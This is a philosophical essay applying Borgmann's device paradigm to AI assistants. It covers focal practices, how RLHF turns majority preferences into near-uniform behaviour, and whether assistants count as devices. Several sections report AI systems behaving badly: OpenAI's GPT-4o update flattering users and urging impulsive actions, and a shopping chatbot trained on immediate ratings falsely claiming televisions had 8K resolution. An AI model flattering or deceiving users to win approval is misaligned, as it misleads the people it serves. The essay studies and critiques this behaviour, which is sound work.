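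Disposability is a real difference, but an engineer could remove it. The employer could put the simulator an hour's drive away, make the woman book a week ahead, and lock the door until she had finished ten kilometres in whatever weather the program generated. Borgmann would surely still say that she had not been running in the mountains. If so, his case depends on the claim that she needs an encounter with the world. Someone who thinks only states of mind matter denies this, and will accept that she is in a room but ask why she should care.

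At this point the argument rests on a widely shared intuition, familiar to philosophers from Robert Nozick's "experience machine" (1974), a thought experiment about plugging into a device that supplies any experience one likes. Borgmann also shows that people who say a practice is valuable for how it makes them feel have no ground for objecting when somebody sells them the feeling separately. The argument is effective against the many people who talk about running or cooking as stress relief but would not accept that consequence. Someone who does accept it has not contradicted herself.

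The argument also shows only that the simulator is not equivalent to the run. The simulator might still be the best thing that happened that year to a woman who can no longer walk.

Borgmann applied the same reasoning to life online, where he thought people were "indifferently present" to one another because anyone could leave at any time. He concluded that a focal practice could not take place on the internet. The patients with ALS whom Feenberg studied are a strong counterexample, and Borgmann himself, in the interview with Wood, called online pictures and messages a blessing in his relations with his daughters and his family in Germany. In his family's case, the internet served people who already knew each other.

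In *Devices of Engagement*, Verbeek objects more broadly that people rarely treat artificial environments as a replacement for the real one. Pilots use flight simulators so that they can fly aeroplanes, and people shop online for objects they will use at home. Computer games are his one exception, and he doubts that they differ much from Monopoly. He also cites Borgmann's own description of virtual reality as "a pale and brittle world" that was bound to remain so, and if that is right, few runners would give up the mountains for it.

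### Burdens worth keeping

The simulator would spare the runner the drive, the gear and the weather, and Borgmann thinks she would be worse off without them. His distinction between good and bad burdens has to explain why she should mind losing these burdens but not the burden of cholera. When Wood asked which burdens people should not want to be rid of, Borgmann listed preparing a meal and getting everyone to the table, reading poetry to one another, going for a walk after dinner, and writing letters. The burden of writing a letter is "gathering our thoughts" and setting them down in a way that someone will remember and cherish. A wedding toast, the example that opened the question about AI assistants, would fit easily on the list.

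Borgmann thinks these good burdens lie mostly in crossing a threshold of effort, and that they disappear once people are across. Television has a low threshold and a low reward, and he cites research showing that people feel worse after two hours of it than before they sat down. A family meal has a high threshold and a high reward. He insists that the meal's threshold is moral rather than material, because sitting down to dinner involves some bother but no danger or great exertion.

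Burdens can be roughly sorted by whether they disappear once a person gets started. A walk after dinner often becomes enjoyable after the first twenty minutes, and cholera doesn't. This test works less well for skills. The difficult early stage of learning the guitar lasts for months, and a learner can't know in advance whether she will ever be glad she got through it. The test also ignores how often a person has to get started. Someone who cooks dinner for six every night may find after a few months that the burden no longer disappears once she begins.

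Borgmann adds a condition that helps with the case of the cook. He told Wood that a focal practice has to come from love of the activity, and that doing it out of guilt or obligation kills it. His father loved gardening and had the children weed and cut the grass, which none of them enjoyed, but all four kept vegetable gardens as adults. The story is charming, but it is about only one family. The condition is also slightly in tension with "come hell or high water", because someone who keeps up a practice however she feels is acting on something like an obligation. Presumably he means that people bind themselves to what they love, as in a marriage, and that this commitment keeps them going on the evenings when they don't feel like it.

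The virtue that gets people over the threshold is what Borgmann calls fortitude, which he regards as the modern descendant of courage. Few people in rich countries now face the dangers that called for a warrior's courage, but they are constantly tempted to do what is easy and comfortable, and fortitude is the ability to resist that temptation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the choice between going for a run and watching television, or between labouring through Plato's *Republic* and asking an AI for a summary. A student with forty other things to read might reasonably take the summary, but by Borgmann's account she should at least notice that she chose it partly because it was easy.

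### Speaking as a witness

Anyone who recommends a focal practice will eventually be told that it may be wonderful for them, but that doesn't make it wonderful. Borgmann answered with what he called deictic discourse, from the Greek *deiknynai*, to show or point out. Aagaard explains that the speaker points away from himself and towards the thing, and talks essentially as a witness. Borgmann even welcomed the sceptic's reply, because it tests the speaker's enthusiasm.

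People talk this way whenever they recommend a novel to a friend. They can't prove that the book is good, but they can describe what to look for, and the friend may read it and remain unconvinced. Borgmann's own descriptions vary in quality. Aagaard, who admires him, says they often hover between kitsch and poetry, though he thinks many readers will still recognise the good run or the great meal in them.

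Borgmann hoped that deictic discourse would serve public life as well as recommendations between friends. Citizens would speak openly about what is worth doing, then decide together to restrain consumption and pay for playing fields, trails and festivals. Deictic discourse is much less suited to these collective decisions than to advice between friends. A hunter and a birdwatcher may both testify sincerely about the same marsh, and the council will still have to vote on how to use it.

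Borgmann admitted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that focal things are not amenable to testing or quantifying. But in an essay on consumption the same year, he called for research into how common focal practices were and how aware people were of them. Researchers can count how many families eat together and ask them the four questions, but Borgmann thinks no survey can establish that dinner deserves its place at the centre of a family's life. He would leave that judgment to people who have tried it and can say why.

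### Effort and meaning

Verbeek thinks Borgmann never settled what engagement is. In *Devices of Engagement*, he separates two meanings. One is exertion, the work needed to get a result, such as chopping wood for the hearth. The other is what he calls focal engagement, in which people do something meaningful for its own sake, such as playing the piano. He argues that Borgmann begins with the first meaning and shifts to the second. The central heating plant relieved people of chopping wood, and Borgmann then offers running and dinner as the remedy, as though they restored what the heating plant removed.

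According to Verbeek, people chopped wood and drew water to get heat and water, not for the intrinsic value of the work, and a boiler or a tap supplies them better. Focal practices never serve a specific goal in this way. "People do not run to move", he writes, and they don't practise the culture of the table to relieve their hunger. A more efficient device therefore can't replace a focal practice or directly erode it. Television threatens focal practices only by taking up evenings that people might have spent on them.

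He then argues that devices can increase engagement of both kinds. An electronic piano needs no tuning, is easy to move and works with headphones, so students in shared houses can keep playing. A CD player lets someone listen closely to several interpretations of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* without finding a pianist. When the record player arrived, enthusiasts founded clubs and magazines. He uses the microwave mainly as an example of added exertion, because a cook who has one may end up making separate portions, one with extra pepper and another without salt. But he also thinks a dedicated cook can use it as part of a focal practice, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later book counts it among the devices that can add meaning. Diane Michelfelder similarly argued in 2000 that people can use the telephone to build community.

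Verbeek distinguishes these cases by asking what the user is involved with. A piano involves the player with the instrument itself. A hearth involves a family with its surroundings, through the wood and the cleaning. A CD player involves the listener with neither the machine nor her surroundings, but it can involve her deeply with the music. So devices usually reduce some kinds of involvement and amplify others, and the critic has to consider all of them before deciding that something has been lost.

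The distinction between exertion and meaning is a good one, and Borgmann needs it too, since he doesn't want to praise pointless effort. But Verbeek overstates it when he says that focal practices never serve specific goals. Running fits his description, while dinner doesn't, because people have to eat, and that need brings them to the table every evening whether or not they feel like being together. Verbeek grants that the tap also ended people's contact with those they met at the well, but he treats this as a side effect. It matters a good deal to Borgmann's argument, because a device that meets a need can also remove an occasion for being together. When family members can each heat a meal at a different hour, they have to decide to eat together, and some families won't.

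### Skis and compact discs

Borgmann's reply begins by agreeing, since he had long counted skis and racing bicycles as instruments. In 2002 he quoted his old endnote, which says that, unlike ordinary devices, they "do not procure but mediate engagement". To procure something is to deliver it as a finished commodity, whereas a skier with skis still has to do the skiing. He says much the same about running shoes, which let people run faster and farther, and about the boots, tents and freeze-dried food that make hiking in the wilderness possible. But he adds that such equipment must serve people's engagement with reality and help disclose it to them.

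The distinction is easy to apply to the electronic piano, which makes no music until someone plays it. It is harder to apply to the CD player, which plays the Bach whether the listener follows every voice or is on the phone in the next room. Skis cannot be used without engagement, but a CD player can, so its effect depends much more on what the listener does.

In his review of Verbeek's book *What Things Do* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Borgmann distinguishes between how people can use devices and how they actually use them. He praises the book warmly and accepts that devices can be engaging, but he questions Verbeek's claim that a CD player in most cases "is more engaging than consumptive". Verbeek supports the claim by saying that people "can involve themselves intensely" with Bach. Borgmann agrees that they can and that it is important to point this out, then asks, "But do they?"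 He asks about the aggregate effect of all the devices at people's disposal, and says that in the United States, at least, the answer is surely depressing.

His question is fair, but he had less evidence for the answer than his tone suggests. In 2002 he wrote that the research on information technology was "on the whole" not encouraging, but the evidence in his endnote is mixed. He cites a survey which found that 57 per cent of people with a computer at home spent less time with family and friends. He also cites a 1998 study of internet use whose methods others had severely criticised, a later study by the same researcher that found no such isolation, and a Pew comparison that showed no significant change between 2000 and 2001.

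Verbeek is right that a device can support a focal practice, and that saving people effort does not in itself deprive them of meaning. But Borgmann is right that showing what a device permits does not establish what it does to most of its users. His distinction between mediating and procuring also holds, as long as it is applied to uses rather than to devices themselves. A student who plays a recording of a sonata to study the phrasing before she practises it uses the CD player much as a skier uses skis, while the same disc played at a dinner party is background music.

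### Drudgery and privilege

Several critics, including Nancy Manikko, Pieter Tijmes and Verbeek, have accused Borgmann of romanticising the past. They say that premodern and modern practices are not comparable, because people used to do these things to survive. A campfire is now recreation, but keeping the household fire going was urgent, tiring and often drudgery. Miller, in *On Instruments and Aesthetics*, likewise criticises a "traditionalistic nostalgia" in accounts like Borgmann's.

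The charge weakens the example of the hearth. In Borgmann's account of the stove, the mother builds the fire, and in 2000 he remarked in brackets that the family member who cooked was female. He noticed the unequal share of the work but made little of it. He held that obligation destroys a focal practice, so a woman who cooked because nobody else would was not engaged in one, however fondly her children remembered the kitchen. The charge largely does not apply to running, because nobody thinks of it as a lost household duty and modern runners depend on modern shoes.

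Borgmann did not want to restore the old household. When Myron Tuman doubted in 2002 that a progressive social programme was compatible with a picture of the family round the stove, Borgmann replied that a family is any two or more people who have cast their lot together, including two women or two men. He would secure this definition by law, but leave shared meals to "example, education, and publication". He also acknowledged that communal celebration has limits, writing that Freiburg's cathedral had been impotent to keep virulent anti-Semitism at bay.

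In 2000, Michael Power criticized Borgmann's recommendations as privileged, arguing that only the "heroic or saintly" could follow them because institutions outside people's control largely dictate their lives. Others have added that many people lack the time or money for focal practices, or need devices to get by. Borgmann replies that the inducements are strong but people can still act. He told Wood that the freedom to live differently lies more in a few fundamental decisions, such as how to arrange the house and what to agree with a spouse, than in daily ones. For example, a couple who put the television somewhere inconvenient don't need heroic self-control to leave it off every evening.

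Borgmann's advice about family meals is good for couples who are both home in the evening. His claim that the threshold of a family meal is moral and not material is false for a parent on the late shift, and he half concedes this when he lists draining work among the reasons people end up in front of the television. His proposals for public facilities answer Power better, because a city that builds running trails and tennis courts lowers the cost for everyone. Borgmann acknowledged that putting the television in the basement and funding baseball fields might look like "pretty weak tea" beside climate change and inequality. A free trail would still be of some use to a nurse who works nights, if she is awake during daylight hours.

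## What preference training rewards and what it leaves out

Borgmann asked what people actually do with the CD player. Preference training starts from much less information, since the judges see only the texts. Fairly simple mathematics explains how a preference held by a modest majority of judges can become something the assistant does almost every time.

### From comparisons to behaviour

The standard form of preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out how it works. They start from a reference model, which engineers have already trained on a set of good answers. In their example, it answers a request for a drink suggestion with coffee or tea, and raters choose between the two. The reward model turns many such choices into a score r for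 any answer, and this formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A's score is higher by 1, about 73 per cent of raters pick A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 per cent do. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

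Preference training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would pick an answer over lower-scoring ones. It doesn't mean that the answer helped the user, and it can't show that the user would have been better off with neither answer.

If the engineers then trained the model only to raise its average score, the assistant would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if raters had favoured it by 51 per cent to 49. So the engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a number called β (beta) sets its strength. Formally, they maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. This problem has an exact solution, in which ∝ means "proportional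 to":

probability of an answer ∝ its probability in the reference model × exp(r / β)

The trained assistant's behaviour therefore depends on what the reference model already tended to write and on how raters judged it. A smaller β gives the raters' judgment more weight.

### The wedding toast in numbers

Suppose the assistant can respond to the man's request for a toast in two ways. Answer A is a finished toast. Answer B is a few questions about his sister and the groom, with an outline for him to fill in. Suppose also, for illustration, that 80 per cent of raters choose A.

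Odds of 80 to 20 are four to one, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the reference model gave A and B equally often, the trained assistant's odds of giving A are 4 raised to the power 1/β. The table also shows the result if the developer asked raters a week after the wedding and only 30 per cent favoured A.

| β | Assistant gives A if 80% of raters choose it | Assistant gives A if 30% of raters choose it |
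|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 3% |

At β = 0.25, the assistant almost always writes the toast in one case and almost never in the other, though the cases differ only in when the developer asked. In both cases, the answer the minority preferred nearly disappears. One rater in five wanted the questions and the outline, but a user would get them about once in 250 requests. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They calculate that at β = 0.1 an answer that 70 per cent of raters prefer appears more than 99 per cent of the time.

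Equal starting odds are unrealistic. A reference model that has learned from examples of requests and good answers will probably just write the toast. If it does so nine times out of ten, then at β = 1 the raters who favour A by four to one raise the figure to 97 per cent, while the raters who favour B a week later lower it only to 79 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, a small open model, one of two randomly generated answers was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, since a text's probability shrinks with every word. The assistant reproduces the raters' shares exactly only when β is 1 and the reference model has no leaning of its own.

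Real training only approximates this, because engineers usually stop before reaching the optimum and the reward model has to estimate how raters would judge prompts that none of them saw. The formula also gives the same result whether 80 per cent of people always want a finished toast or everyone wants one four times out of five. If the other 20 per cent are mostly brothers and best men who care about speaking for themselves, a single score for each answer doesn't reflect that unless something in the prompt identifies them.

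### What raters are asked, and when

A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on what happens afterwards. A conscientious rater can imagine the man standing up on Saturday and mark the answers accordingly, but consequences she doesn't think of have no effect on training.

It also matters who rates the responses. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that the person who wrote the prompt may have different preferences from somebody else, and that researchers have hardly studied the difference. The newsletter Interconnects quotes his view that sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. A stranger has less reason to enjoy reading that the user's business plan is brilliant. But a stranger who compares two toasts also loses nothing by choosing the finished one.

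In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers and tested what happens when the advice is rated later. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask. In one version of the training, a judge rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, the judge first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the shopper bought had the 8K resolution he needed. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played both the shopper and the judge.

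According to the researchers, the difference arises because someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the shopper optimistic. Exaggeration doesn't improve a rating based on a simulated outcome, because that outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on simulated outcomes said that none of the options had it.

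The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with the two chatbots. Participants rated them almost equally at first, 3.74 out of 5 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Among buyers, 64 per cent of those who used the chatbot with immediate training chose to return their purchase, which was the measure of regret, compared with 23 per cent of those who used the one with hindsight training.

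This is good evidence that when people are asked for their preferences can change what an assistant learns to do, but it is weaker evidence about toasts. The models were small, the shopping was simulated, and "hindsight" meant finding out a fact a few minutes later. The first chatbot also gave false information, whereas a finished toast doesn't deceive the person who asked for it. Hindsight usually doesn't show people how the alternative would have turned out. A man who gave a borrowed toast to loud applause might be delighted with it a week later, and he would have no way of knowing what the phone call to his mother would have been like.

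### The GPT-4o update

The effects of short-term feedback became public in April 2025 with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

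OpenAI explained that it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe, in line with its behaviour specification and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI thought this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But by its account, the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

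Most of OpenAI's checks before release relied on the same kind of evidence. Its automated evaluations looked good, although none measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The episode shows that a developer can train an assistant on what people like in the moment and get behaviour that the developer's own specification discourages. It doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, listed fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors, and published no experiment that separated their effects.

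In an earlier post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, it again said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. This correction is sensible and resembles the question asked a week later, but the measure is still satisfaction. The sycophancy came to light within days because users could see it on the screen. Nobody would have noticed so quickly if an update had made people slightly less likely to write their own toasts, and some users would have been pleased with the change.

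### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

The word "preference" covers several things that can conflict. A stated preference is what someone says they want, a revealed preference is what their choices suggest, and a reflective preference is what they would want after informed consideration. A man may tell a friend that he would like to write a toast himself, then ask the assistant for a finished one on Thursday night. His reflective preference could match either one. He may decide that he was tired when he asked and will regret it, or that he said he wanted to write the toast only because it sounded like the right thing to say.

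A rater who compares two toasts for a stranger is usually judging which text better answers the request, so her choice is none of these three kinds of preference about his life. She may rate the finished toast higher and still write her own for her brother's wedding. When users rate the answers themselves, their ratings are closer to stated preferences about an answer they have just read.

Asking people later brings the label closer to a reflective preference, but the two aren't the same, because people adapt to what they have. Someone who has used an assistant for every letter and speech for five years may sincerely say that he doesn't miss writing them, and it would be hard to tell whether he had learned something about himself or merely got used to not writing.

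### The argument against preferences as the target

The problems described so far could come from measuring preferences badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the problem is more basic than that. They oppose a "preferentist" approach made up of four ideas, and they find some or all of these ideas behind most methods of making AI systems do what people want. They describe their arguments as brief, wide-ranging and not meant to be decisive.

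One of these ideas is that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and that a numerical score for each outcome can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people make systematic mistakes, so their choices are a poor guide to what they want. Scores that add up moment by moment also cannot easily represent the wish to keep a promise or to live a life that forms a coherent story. And some options are hard to rank. They give the example of a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom, who may prefer neither without being indifferent between them.

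Their most important point for Borgmann's purposes is that preference is a "thin" concept. It records that one option ranks above another, but not why. Most of the concepts people reason with, such as beauty, humour and health, are "thick", meaning they describe and evaluate at once. People work out their preferences from reasons of this kind, weighing them against one another where they can. One rater may pick the finished toast because it is funnier, another because the outline felt like homework, and a third because they assumed the wedding was tomorrow. All three choices produce the same label in the training data. When somebody later asks for help with a eulogy, the reward model has to generalise from labels that omit the reason. If the reason was humour, the preference shouldn't carry over to the eulogy.

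Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, the average score of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They add that the theory provides no way to judge which preferences are worth having. Someone could be perfectly consistent in pursuing a trivial or cruel goal.

The remaining two ideas concern whose preferences an AI system should satisfy. If it serves one person, the preferentist answer is to satisfy that person's preferences. But preferences change through learning, drift, deliberate effort, and oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant could aim at what its user would want if better informed, which handles learning reasonably well but not changes that leave the person no better informed. If the system serves many people, the preferentist answer is to add their preferences together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine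 asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, and a simple tally would leave out the rights of the stories' writers.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align each system with norms suited to its social role, rather than with preferences, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants, and it leaves hard choices to the user while helping them choose well. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It also considers other people and may refuse to help its user harm them.

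They add that developers are partly doing this already. Raters typically judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, so their choices serve as evidence about the standard. This distinction has consequences even though, as a defender of preferences could point out, somebody has to write and interpret every norm, so preferences come back in at another level. 80 per cent of raters can be wrong about the toast only if their choices are treated as evidence about what a good assistant would do, rather than as the target. A developer then has a reason to check.

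Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that their proposal leaves a good deal open. A good private secretary writes the boss's toasts, but a writing teacher who did the same for her students would be failing at her job, so the norms depend on which role the developer has in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that reward-based training can be adequate for narrow tasks in which people know how to weigh their values, such as solving maths homework, where the trade-off is between correctness and verbosity. Borgmann would surely have objected to that example. A pupil does homework to become someone who can solve the problem, and a correct and concise answer from an assistant does little for that unless she works through it herself.

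### Rubrics, model judges and task rewards

By 2026, human comparisons were only one part of training. Developers could also reward a model for results that a program checks, such as whether its code passes tests. For open-ended requests, researchers increasingly had another model judge responses against a written rubric.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. The rubric for a request consists of criteria, each with a weight. The judge model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is then

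r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

A hypothetical rubric for the toast gives 2 points for using the couple's names correctly, 3 for being funny, 3 for being warm and 1 for lasting about two minutes. The finished toast meets all four criteria and scores 9/9. The questions and outline use the names but aren't yet funny, warm or two minutes long, so they score 2/9. Suppose the developer adds a criterion worth w points, "leaves the speaker to say something of his own", which only the questions and outline meet. The finished toast then scores 9/(9 + w) and the questions and outline score (2 + w)/(9 + w), so they score higher than the toast only if w is greater than 7.

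A rubric improves on a bare comparison because it can include a reason, the thick content that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say preferences lose. It can even include what the user does for himself. But somebody has to think of that criterion, decide when it applies, and give it more than twice the weight of being funny. Most raters probably wouldn't suggest such a criterion unprompted.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports that rubrics often miss important qualities, combine separate ones or favor the worse answer. It proposes breaking coarse criteria into finer ones and removing the bad ones. One of its main measures of success is how well the judge then predicts people's preferences between answers. Where developers test rubrics this way, human comparisons are still the final standard, and a criterion that most people don't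 care about would look like an error.

Task rewards are even further from Borgmann's concern. A test suite can show that a program works, which is what a professional programmer on a deadline needs, but not whether a student who asked for help understands it. Rewarding correct results is an effective way to train an assistant to produce them, so it strengthens the assistant's tendency to supply the commodity unless another training signal accounts for the person's own part in the work.

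With either change, the reward is still limited to what the developer has chosen to compare, write down or check. The newer methods make that choice more explicit and therefore easier to argue about.

### If reflective preferences were perfectly met

If a developer solved all these problems, and an assistant always did what each user would want after informed consideration, Borgmann would have less to complain about than one might expect. He never discussed such a system, so this has to be inferred from his other arguments. The assistant would give the questions and the outline to a man who would, on reflection, want to write his own toast, and finished reports to the manager with forty status reports.

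Borgmann might first object to the convenience. He thought the burden of writing a letter was gathering one's thoughts, and an assistant that works out what its users would conclude spares them from reaching the conclusion themselves. Reflection would become part of the machinery. The objection is weaker than it looks, because many people would, on reflection, want to do their own reflecting, and a perfect assistant would let them. It applies only to people who wouldn't mind having the assistant reflect for them.

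A better objection is that what people would want on reflection depends on when in their lives they reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that people can change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it better. Nobody can fully inform a child about the violin before she has learned to play it. A defender of preferences could appeal to what she would want after ten years of practice. But ten years of devotion to almost anything tends to make people glad of it, so we can't use that later preference to decide whether she should take up the violin, chess or neither.

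Shared practices cause a separate problem. Each member of a family might, on reflection, want to eat together if the others will be there, but prefer a tray in front of a screen if they won't. Both arrangements are stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. An assistant that serves each person perfectly could therefore keep them all content with their trays. Moving to shared meals takes an agreement among them, which is something like the negotiation Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, on the scale of a household.

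Borgmann would disagree most deeply with preferentists about why the family meal matters. He thought people are right to want it because it is good, whereas preferentists think it is good for people because they would want it. A preferentist can fairly ask who is entitled to call the meal good if the family, fully informed, still disagrees. Borgmann thought obligation killed a practice, so he would have wanted someone who loves such meals to invite the family to one rather than have anyone force them. This is harder for an assistant, which has never shared a meal, though it can pass on what people say about the meals they have shared.

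## Whether an AI assistant is a device

An assistant that hands over a finished wedding toast looks like one of Borgmann's devices, and training it on raters' choices looks like a way of making it more of one. The argument behind both impressions has seven steps:

1. Something is a device if it makes a separable commodity available, hides the machinery that produces it, and relieves the user of the other demands that used to come with it.
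2. An AI assistant makes a separable commodity available.
3. It hides its machinery.
4. It relieves the user of those other demands.
5. So an AI assistant is a device.
6. Training on preferences selects for assistants that do these three things better.
7. So training on preferences makes AI assistants more device-like.

The argument takes its definition of a device from Borgmann, who later softened it by treating things and devices as two ends of a continuum. The argument can therefore show at most that AI assistants are close to the device end. Its other premises are claims about AI systems, and some are better supported than others.

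### Instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy

Borgmann held that "whatever is truly available is a device", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and current assistants have most of the four marks of availability. An assistant can write a toast in seconds. Some requests take longer, but the wait doesn't matter much if the user doesn't have to do anything during it. Similarly, a boiler can take an hour to warm a cold house, but nobody has to stand beside it.

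Assistants are also close to ubiquitous, since companies have built them into phones, office software and email. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes how easy they may become to use. Apple promised a version of its assistant Siri that would know what was in a user's calendar, messages and email. Someone with a meeting across town would ask Siri when to leave, instead of looking up the time, searching her email for the address, pasting it into a map and working out the answer herself. Few people understand how email or maps work, but users still connect the two themselves, and an assistant would take over even that.

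Of Borgmann's criteria for a device, safety fits an AI assistant least well. Text can't burn anyone as a stove can, but an assistant can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. One shopping chatbot, for example, described televisions as having 8K resolution when they didn't. The man who asked for a toast will catch an invented story about how his sister met the groom because he knows the real one, but someone who asks for a summary of a lease may not notice a missing clause until the landlord points it out.

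In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Wei Roy Hua, of the company 8T5 Innovations, argues that when text takes almost no effort to produce with AI, checking it becomes the slow part of the job. Hua calls this a "verification bottleneck" and says it turns office workers into "adversarial auditors" of what the machine writes. A householder, by contrast, never has to check whether the radiators are giving off real heat. For now, anyone who relies on an assistant for something important often has to choose between checking its work, which brings back some of the burden, and trusting it, which isn't safe.

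This may change, because devices can start out dangerous and grow safer, as gas heating did. Assistants also offer a kind of safety that Borgmann didn't list. Schiller and colleagues report studies in which users of companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner, valued the chatbots' constant availability and lack of judgement. If the man rang his mother for a story instead, she might well criticise him for leaving the toast until Thursday.

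### What the assistant is there for

Borgmann identifies a device's commodity by asking what the device is there for. That question has no short answer for a general-purpose assistant, which can write a toast, test someone on French verbs and plan a garden. "Text" covers all of these, but as vaguely as "goods" covers what a department store sells. If the assistant has no particular commodity, it is hard to see how anyone could separate the commodity from the machinery.

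Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, goes further and imagines computers with no fixed applications, on which a language model writes the software as a person works. In one example, a person sketches a garden on a tablet, and the system adds plant icons and a slider that shows the beds in different seasons. When she draws a pond, the system adds ripples and a note that the pond may need a filter. When she writes "Show to Maria", it offers to share the sketch. Within a few minutes the tablet has been a drawing pad, a simulator and a messaging program, and nobody chose any of these in advance. Rost calls this "co-disclosure", meaning that the person and the model settle together, as they work, what the computer is.

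Rost invented his examples and offers them as a way of thinking about design rather than as evidence about users. They also make an awkward case against calling assistants devices. In his other example, a user types "To Stephanie" on a blank screen. The system sets up an email, fills in the address, recalls that the two of them share a shopping list and offers to insert it. Each of these is a small commodity, and the system supplies some of them before the user thinks to ask. A machine that can become whichever device the user wants still acts as a device each time. The garden is a better counterexample, mainly because the person does the drawing.

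Borgmann's question has an answer when asked about a single request rather than the assistant as a whole. Brake's examples fit this reading better than they fit his claim that AI is "the quintessential device". They are essays without the work of writing, company without other people, and pictures without pencil or paint. Each is a separate commodity, and in each case someone could use the same program differently. Brake also sees great potential for AI in medicine and clean energy, so he doesn't condemn everything such a device might deliver.

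### A servant without moods

An assistant's machinery is thoroughly hidden. The user sees a text box, but not the data centres, the neural network or the people who compared answers during training. Rosauer observes that people can be part of hidden machinery. He compares the workers behind next-day deliveries and social media feeds to servants whose employers gave them a separate staircase. The raters who picked the better of two toasts are in much the same position.

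An AI assistant is also more opaque than a microchip. Engineers designed the chip's circuits, but the numbers inside a language model come from training, and engineers can't simply look up why the assistant chose a joke about the groom's cooking. After its GPT-4o update began flattering people, OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of the causes.

AI assistants are more opaque than the argument needs, and their opacity differs from the kind Borgmann had in mind, which went together with relief from work. An assistant that puzzles its developers demands a lot of work from them, including employing testers to keep watching it, so machinery that is inconspicuous to users is very conspicuous to developers. Users can also inspect what an assistant makes, which nobody can do with warmth. Anyone can read the text of a toast line by line, and a programmer can read code, but the reason the assistant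 wrote that toast and not another stays hidden.

Borgmann compares a furnace to a lord's servants, and the comparison suits AI assistants even better. The user gives orders in plain speech, as the lord did, but doesn't have to deal with a servant's moods. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) describes chatbots as text automata that companies have shaped into a "commodity service". A friend hearing about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, start to worry, or look for a tactful way to describe it differently, while a chatbot can keep the same tone throughout. Schiller and colleagues add that a human assistant has her own position in the world, whereas an AI assistant has only its user's.

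AI assistants sometimes resist their users. Cuffari and colleagues note that a chatbot may argue with someone who thinks the earth is flat, or avoid a subject altogether, as DeepSeek's does with Tiananmen. Getting a chatbot to do what the user wants can also be exasperating. But Cuffari and colleagues distinguish this from the friction between friends, and Borgmann's example of the lord helps to explain why. A chatbot's refusal is more like a thermostat locked by a landlord than a servant's bad temper, because the user doesn't have to consider anyone's feelings to get around it.

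Agents are a harder case. An agent is an assistant that carries out a series of actions on someone's behalf, such as booking a table or editing files. If the man had connected one to his email and it had asked his mother for a funny story without checking with him, he would have noticed the machinery at once and had to explain the message to her. Schiller and colleagues cite a definition on which an AI assistant should act in line with its user's expectations, which includes avoiding actions that would surprise the user. This comes close to requiring that the machinery stay inconspicuous.

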